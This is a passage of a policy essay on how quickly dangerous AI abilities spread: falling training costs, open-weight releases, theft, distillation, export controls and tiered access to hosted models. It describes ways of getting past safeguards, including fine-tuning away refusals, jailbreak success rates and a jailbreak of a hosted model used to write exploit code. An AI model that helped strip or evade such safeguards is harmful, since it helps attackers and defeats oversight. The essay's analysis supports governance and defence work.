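| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

The extra wait is the same for a rich group and a poor one, and it happens only once. If the cost falls sixfold a year and the government wants to keep the group out for five years longer than the 2.6 years in the table, its controls would have to multiply the group's costs by nearly 7,800. This arithmetic underlies Toner's warning that a lasting ban would have to become more and more invasive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that inspectors would have to expand their monitoring over time, or monitor a great deal of computing power from the start.

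The example's starting cost is somewhat low, since a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the ability initially cost $500 million, the group would have to wait another 1.5 years if costs fell threefold a year, or another 0.9 years if they fell sixfold. It would also need skilled engineers, because a large training run is hard to manage even for people who can pay for it.

### How fast the cost falls

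The answer depends heavily on g, and researchers' estimates of it vary widely. Most of the estimates are for the computation needed for training, not its price in dollars. Chips also improve by about 1.3× a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the two rates multiply. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the cost therefore falls nearly fourfold, which would shorten the 4.2-year wait to about 3.4 years.

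In an older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found slower progress in image recognition. They calculated that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. At that rate, the group in the example would wait more than eight years.

For language models, the usual figure is the threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues cite in their treaty. It comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first, largest stage of their training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later arrived at about sixfold. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to score 179 models on a single scale. Then they assumed that

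capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same recipe throughout each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

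Only 12 models determine k in this calculation, and small changes in k change the result a lot. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold annual falls, while the third implies a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference, though they trust the third figure less. Their full range is from 1×, which means no progress, to 50×.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI's technical governance team, used a more direct method. For each of several benchmark scores, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and drew a line through those points to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average rate was nearly 60× a year and the median was 16×. Scher's own best guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the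 true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

One unusual model can badly distort a line like this. Grok 3, which xAI trained on a huge amount of compute, was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Grok 3 had used far more compute than the score required, so the gap does not show that training became ten times more efficient in a week.

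Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, at first thought that Grok 3 and a large Llama model accounted for most of Scher's result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×, and Shah accepted the correction. Shah had two stronger reasons to think the method exaggerates progress. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and newer "reasoning" models use extra compute each time they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Still, Shah agreed that 3× was too low. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall twentyfold, and Shah forecast a fall of about thirteenfold.

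Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running models instead. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition between companies, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Amodei. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because a fall in the price of running a model doesn't show how quickly a newcomer could train one.

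*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes the uncertainty mainly to a shortage of good data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The author guesses that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty times. He or she also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including data generated by other models, rather than from new algorithms.

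A government worried about terrorists needs to know how quickly latecomers can repeat something that a leading company has already done, which Scher calls catch-up progress. It may well be faster than progress at the frontier, since latecomers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of existing models. Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew had been trained this way, so their main estimate may be too low for catch-up progress. But Scher notes that their results were similar when they included those models.

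A group with very little money might gain less from algorithmic progress, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network they replaced. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this pattern holds for other improvements, costs will fall more slowly for small runs than for large ones. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train a recent frontier model.

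A range of sixfold to twentyfold a year seems sensible for planning. The group with $1 million would then wait about 1.5 to 2.5 years, and a tenfold rise in its costs would add about 9 to 15 months. That could be long enough to buy masks or repair much of the world's important software, but is probably too short to develop a universal flu vaccine.

The rate may also change as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In 49% of the simulations, progress kept accelerating even with no additional chips or researchers. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which estimates differ by a factor of ten. If progress did accelerate this way and the results reached outsiders, every wait in the table would be an overestimate.

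### Publication, theft and copying

Most attackers would not need to train a model from scratch, since they could steal one, distil one, or wait for a developer to publish one. A dangerous capability therefore stays scarce only until the first of these routes opens.

At present, a dangerous capability usually spreads fastest through the publication of open models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The gap used to be longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of about a year.

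Even if training costs fell sixtyfold a year, the group with $1 million would have to wait 13 months before it could afford to train its own version of a $100 million model. If an open version appears after four months, the group can download that instead. Chip controls that multiplied its training costs by ten would then not delay the group, because it would not need to train a model.

Applying the formula to the companies that publish models makes the short lag less surprising. If one of them can spend $50 million, half the original cost, and costs fall sixfold a year, it will catch up in less than five months. The spread of a dangerous ability therefore depends less on a terrorist group's budget than on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. Persuading or forcing a few such companies to withhold their most dangerous models could achieve far more than making training harder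 for everyone else.

However, the measured lags are averages across many abilities or tasks. Developers could publish a model that is generally four months behind but has had much less training in virology. They could also publish something sooner than expected. A government that relied on four months' warning of a specific danger would be taking a considerable risk.

Theft could happen on the day a company finishes training a dangerous model, or never. Falling costs make it more likely, because more companies will hold a model worth stealing and a thief can target the one with the weakest security. Suppose each company with a dangerous model has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If five companies have such a model, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 41%.

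Distillation can also shorten the wait. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. A saving of about thirty times would let a group skip roughly three years of waiting if training costs fell threefold a year, or nearly two years if they fell sixfold. But DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and a distilled copy of a frontier model might lose the difficult skills an attacker wanted. Subtracting these years from a wait based on Scher's faster estimates would also be double counting, because those estimates already include models trained on other models' outputs.

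A government that wants to keep an ability scarce for two years must therefore deal with all of these routes. If it secures the weights and restricts chips but lets companies publish equivalent models after four months, the ability stays scarce for only four months. This strengthens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that a long delay would require very broad powers. It also means a narrow measure can be worthwhile if it closes the route that would otherwise open first.

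### Whether attackers could afford to run the model

A group that has downloaded or stolen a model still has to pay to run it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and working longer on each problem. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI abstract puzzles. If a dangerous ability at first requires that kind of spending, a small group that has the weights may still be unable to afford to use it.

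This protection also weakens over time. Although the best performance is getting more expensive, the cost of any given level of performance is falling five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, something a hundred times too expensive for a group would become affordable in two to three years. In one of the tests, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell fastest for the highest range of scores, at 31-fold a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which models the gap between the best systems and those that someone on a fixed budget can run, makes a similar assumption. If running costs fall tenfold, the same user can run a model ten times larger.

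Scher doubts that running costs would stop many attackers even at the start. One study that used language models to develop software exploits spent about $24 on each success. Shah agreed that models cost very little to run on today's tasks, but thought the cost still matters at the frontier of economically useful work. Both may be right, because the cost depends on the attack. Someone trying to make a virus may need good answers to a limited number of questions, whereas a criminal who wanted thousands of AI agents to attack different companies for weeks would pay much more. High running costs are therefore more likely to limit the size of a cyberattack than to prevent a biological attack.

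### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Some people argue that a capability matters less by the time it spreads, because defenders will have something better. Pilz and colleagues give this idea some support, since the leading companies keep benefiting from the performance effect and tend to increase their spending faster than anyone else. Those companies could use their newest models to find software flaws before criminals with older models do. Toner thinks this could work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one way to use the adaptation buffer, not as a reason to keep models from spreading.

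The argument is strongest for software, where a good model can both find a flaw and help write the patch. Even there, Project Glasswing's partners and volunteer maintainers fell far behind in fixing the flaws Claude found. A defensive system may also need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which Pilz and colleagues point out would create new risks.

In biology, having a better model than an attacker may not be enough to defend against them. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The attacker's model only has to be good enough to design one agent that works. Once it is, the defender's lead in general ability helps much less, although the defender could still run many more copies of its model to search for a treatment.

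The size of the lead also depends on the attacker. It is greatest against individuals who train their own models on small budgets, and smaller against states or irresponsible companies. But Epoch estimates that an individual who downloads the best open model is only a few months behind. Defenders would then have only those months to find the weaknesses, fix them and get the fixes to everyone who needs them.

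## Keeping model weights from being published or stolen

Weights are the most direct target for restrictions on spread because they are the finished product. A group that obtains chips or a training method still has to build a model, while a group with the weights only has to run one. Outsiders can get a dangerous model's weights if the company that trained it publishes them or if somebody steals them.

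### Why nobody can undo a release

When a developer publishes weights, people save copies on their own machines and build new models from them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Those models and the saved copies would remain even if Alibaba deleted the originals. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from dozens of technology firms that favour open weights, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

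Publication also weakens the safeguards. A hosted model's filters run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The weights do include the model's trained refusals, but further training can remove them. This fine-tuning needs far less computation than building the model did, because the knowledge is already in the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can get past the safeguards by jailbreaking, or finding prompts that make a model ignore its rules.

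Some open models resist jailbreaks better than others. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. But a low score on such a test is only weak evidence that a model would still refuse these requests after being retrained, which a terrorist group with the weights and a competent engineer could do.

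### Five ways to limit publication

The mildest option is to let developers decide whether to publish their weights. Leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models private. According to the Manhattan Institute, they also withhold the weights of older models, partly because they fear distillation. But a developer who disagrees with a voluntary policy can still publish, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model that approached the performance of the best American models.

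A developer could instead agree to wait before publishing, as Toner suggests, but a short wait wouldn't let defenders do much. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, eleven days later, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Companies outside the agreement could also ignore it. If an American company waited a year and a foreign competitor published an equivalent model in the meantime, defenders would have less than a year. Open models now trail the frontier by only a few months.

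A stricter rule would require each model to pass a test for dangerous abilities before its developer could publish it. Evaluators would have to treat an open-weight model as a determined attacker would, including by retraining it, because people who download the model may be able to remance its refusals. After a model passed, a user could still teach it some of the biology it lacked. A developer could also avoid the test by publishing from a country that didn't require one. Blocking a model that failed would protect people less if similar models were available from abroad, but evaluators could use those models as a baseline, since an American model adds little risk if it is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download.

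Under a licensing system, a developer could not publish a model's weights until the government gave permission. This would close a gap left by a testing requirement, because the weights would stay unpublished if officials were unsure what the test results meant. It would also give officials much more power over research. Developers could try to stay just under the threshold that triggered the requirement, and an employee could bypass the system by leaking the weights anonymously.

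A ban on publishing weights is the strictest option. It could be narrow, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for models with the skills of an expert virologist, or it could cover open weights in general. A domestic ban would restrain law-abiding companies and universities, but not leakers or foreign developers. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse at home. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so a ban might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

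The essay *Responsibility follows control* proposes that governments block a release only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This demanding standard seems reasonable for most models. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would probably meet it, since rules on use would do little to deter someone planning mass murder.

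All five options are more useful if foreign developers also refrain from publishing their models. An American rule keeps an ability scarce only if nobody abroad has published a model that has it. The best American open models are currently weaker than the best Chinese ones, so a rule that delayed only those American models would deny attackers very little. Such a rule would matter much more if a leading American company decided to publish its best model, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

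### China's draft licence

The second possibility became a little more realistic on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the export of weights and source code for some of the most advanced models. It would apply to models that were trained on "important data" (information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked) and that either have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, also lists a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and describes the size, training and ranking thresholds as separate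 from the rule about important data.

The ministry said it was worried that non-state actors might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped China would have this selfish motive for controlling the technology's spread.

However, the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and it provides for streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports that involve open-source AI. If Moonshot could get an automatic licence for its next model, attackers abroad could download it just as they can download Kimi K3. The rule would then mainly give the Chinese government a record of releases and a way to refuse them later.

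Record-keeping seems to be part of the aim. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final, which no earlier revision of the list had required. ChinaTalk thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license, and notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. The ministry set a 15 November deadline for comments.

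### What the United States has tried

The American government briefly had a licensing rule for exporting model weights, but it did not cover published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created export classification 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

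Under the exclusion, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to post them online for everyone. This odd result is the subject of *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exclusion to the fact that nobody can practically contain the distribution of weights after publication. That supports exempting weights that are already public, but it is a poor reason to exempt their first publication, which is the last point at which a licence could make a difference.

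The Trump administration stopped enforcing the classification in May 2025 and was still not enforcing it in July 2026. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The Commerce Department did use its export powers in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but those were hosted models whose weights had never left the company.

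That same month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. Companies could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the final text rules out treating the programme as mandatory or as a form of licensing.

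Officials described the resulting framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that the framework would most likely affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials also told the companies that they might extend it to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

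The exemption is easy to defend for Chinese models, because a voluntary programme depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, and one source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). It is much harder to defend for American models, because developers can't withdraw an open-weight model if testers find a problem after its release. The framework therefore exempts the American models that most need early testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk.

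### Rules on who may use Chinese models

Congress has focused on which models American organisations use. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they made 12 recommendations, including a ban on these models in federal systems and federal contract work. They also want operators of critical infrastructure to remove the models from sensitive functions. The government had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

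Chinese models are popular in the United States because they are cheap and good enough. In August, OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, sent 60% of its American traffic, measured by amount of text, to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, in Lawfare). American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, and the coding company Cursor built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

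The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. In a November Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times, three people described the plan as a way to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

These measures might reduce American dependence on China, or the risk that a Chinese model writes insecure code for a government office. They would do almost nothing to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, because terrorists don't have federal contracts or any reason to disclose anything. Uren finds the committees' account of the specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and thinks the greater danger is that China wins the market.

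One of the committees' recommendations, a national initiative to build American open models, would increase the supply of open weights. It would provide public computing power and lawful access to the outputs of frontier models for training. Uren calls the idea great, and it may be great industrial policy. But it would help more developers reach the frontier and then publish their models, so keeping dangerous abilities scarce would require a strict test before each release.

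### The argument over a ban

After Kimi K3 appeared, some American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and much of the technology industry objected. An open letter of 24 July made much the same economic case for open weights as the Cato Institute. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories within three days, and the number later passed 230. Google and OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

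The letter's best argument about safety is that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. For example, Hugging Face's staff had just used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July break-in after safeguards on leading hosted models blocked their requests for help.

The letter is less convincing about when governments should act. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard would be sensible for a product that a company could recall, but published weights cannot be recalled. The first demonstrated harm might be an attack, and the government could not then take the model away from other attackers.

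On 27 July, Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He argued that this fear has nothing to do with whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

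His second fear is that models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or won't behave as their developers intend. He accepted that open weights may increase these risks, but argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a strong objection to the ban officials were considering, but it doesn't apply to a ban on publishing dangerous models.

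Amodei instead proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and was especially doubtful about biology.

If the third measure let a government block the release of a model that failed testing, it would amount to a ban on publishing the most dangerous weights, much like the one Hendrycks and colleagues want. It could also favour companies such as Anthropic, because a developer that hosts its model can pass by adding filters and monitoring that an open-weight developer can't enforce. That would be fair if open weights really did add risk, and Amodei says testing should determine whether they do. He also concedes that testing would have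 to be global to work, which means including China. He thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks because it would be in danger too.

Export controls could still help without any such agreement. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so the controls work only at the right chokepoints. Amodei's first two measures target such chokepoints, because a Chinese developer needs chips and access to American models before it has any weights to publish. Restricting them might weaken or delay its next model, but it would do nothing about Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

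The Manhattan Institute would rather compete with Chinese models than try to stop them. American companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes that any company claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the company's secrets. The institute thinks such models are possible but admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow.

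This trade would avoid one weakness of a unilateral ban, that customers turn to foreign models. It would also establish testing before release for at least some American open models, which the August framework doesn't do. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to approve models on time. Each country might also treat the other's latest release as proof that its own next one adds little danger. Both could then keep publishing more capable models without either appearing to take a large step.

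### Protecting weights from thieves

Limits on publication are pointless if somebody steals a model's weights and posts them online. People usually describe protection against theft using the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report defines each level by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
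|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each level also protects against the attackers covered by the levels below it. To reach a higher level, a company would keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and limit how much data can leave. It would also prepare for an employee who turns against it. At the higher levels, it would need hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while chips are using them. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level could not be achieved at the time and would require help from national security agencies.

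A government mainly worried about terrorists should therefore aim for the third level. This is roughly the standard Hendrycks and colleagues ask for, and it is much cheaper to reach than the fifth. But every company with a comparable model has to reach it, because a thief needs only one such model.

A company's level can also fall without any change in its defences, because the scale depends on what each kind of attacker can do, and AI is making less skilled attackers more capable. If a criminal gang could run agents as good as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, it might get past defences that would have stopped it in 2024. Companies may have to keep improving their security just to stay at the third level.

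Security is most valuable for models that are well ahead of any open model. Spies and criminals want these models most, since they have little reason to steal a model when a competitor has already published one that is as good.

Even perfect security for model weights would not prevent distillation. Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to help build Kimi K3, and Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If those developers then publish their models, anyone may be able to download a free model with much of the original's ability, even if the original's weights never leaked or were stolen.

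## Limiting who may use a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can answer one customer and refuse another, and it can tighten the rules when it finds a problem.

The most basic control is to refuse dangerous requests from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this control for Claude Fable 5, a public model. Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests, and smaller AI systems called classifiers block exchanges that look like harmful hacking. But a security engineer and a criminal hacker may ask the same question about the same software. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and passes them to an older model. This "safety margin" annoys honest users, but it means that someone who gets past a classifier may reach only harmless material.

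Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a class of behaviours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but Anthropic expects somebody eventually will.

Identity checks link an account to a named person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return and easier for the police to find one. But they don't reveal what a customer intends, they reduce privacy, and some honest people will lack the right documents. Individuals who want OpenAI's cyber tools must also meet requirements for hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. These physical devices protect against a criminal taking over an approved person's account.

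Companies can also vet customers, limit sensitive abilities to those with a legitimate use for them, and then monitor what they do. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. Monitoring is most useful against a hacking campaign that lasts for days, and much less useful against someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen, because the company can't take the answer back by closing the account.

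### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a programme that gives security professionals three levels of access beyond what the public gets. The table is based on Help Net Security's account of the programme.

| Access | Who can get it | Work it allows | Time to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code | None |
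| Defense | Security teams, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also analysing malware, investigating break-ins and confirming flaws | A few days |
| Red Team | Companies' and governments' own testing teams, and security testing firms | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Up to a few weeks |
| Specialized | A few organisations, reviewed together with the American government | Also testing high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | Case by case |

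Anthropic tested three levels of access to Claude Opus 5.5 by giving the model ten multistage hacking challenges at each level, with five attempts per challenge. At the public level, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and 34 attempts succeeded.

All three results came from the same model, so only the customer's status kept the ability from the public. That makes an approved customer's login worth stealing. The test also used a fixed set of challenges, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who disguised each request as routine maintenance.

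The main drawbacks of these controls for legitimate users are delays and reduced privacy. A testing firm may wait weeks for Red Team Access, though it can use Defense Access in the meantime, and an independent researcher can't get Red Team Access at all. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data, which may include details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store this data in cloud systems they control.

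OpenAI runs a similar two-tier programme, Daybreak. Thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it by September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is fair whenever an open model is nearly as good as the hosted one. Open models are only months behind, so a company that takes weeks to approve a defender uses up a good part of the time in which its restrictions help.

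### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the American government tried a much cruder distinction, between Americans and foreigners. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

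The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Mitchell the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

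Anthropic replied that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and a bypass that exposed minor flaws in one trial might have exposed worse ones in the next.

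Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order required a licence before the company gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

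Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June. It said it had instantly lost its main development tool and called the harm "existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Three days later Lutnick partly relented and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, all American. Roughly 200 firms had access to Mythos before the shutdown, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". That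 same day OpenAI, also under government pressure, limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had individually approved.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

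The order therefore worked better as leverage over Anthropic than as a way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, came close to admitting this at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process. After what happened in June, companies may not feel that the process is voluntary.

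### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two unusual features of American export law. One is the "is informed" letter, which the bureau can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would need. The government had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the hearing that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

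The other is the "deemed export" rule. If an American engineer gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though nothing has left the country. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners who are lawful permanent residents. It also covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer counts as one.

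The rule fits model weights quite well, because an Anthropic employee who works directly with them has access to the technology itself. An ordinary customer never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, under a rule the bureau issued in 2016, potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The bureau also said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power.

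The government could try to avoid this problem by focusing on the models' answers. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. But in his letter, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

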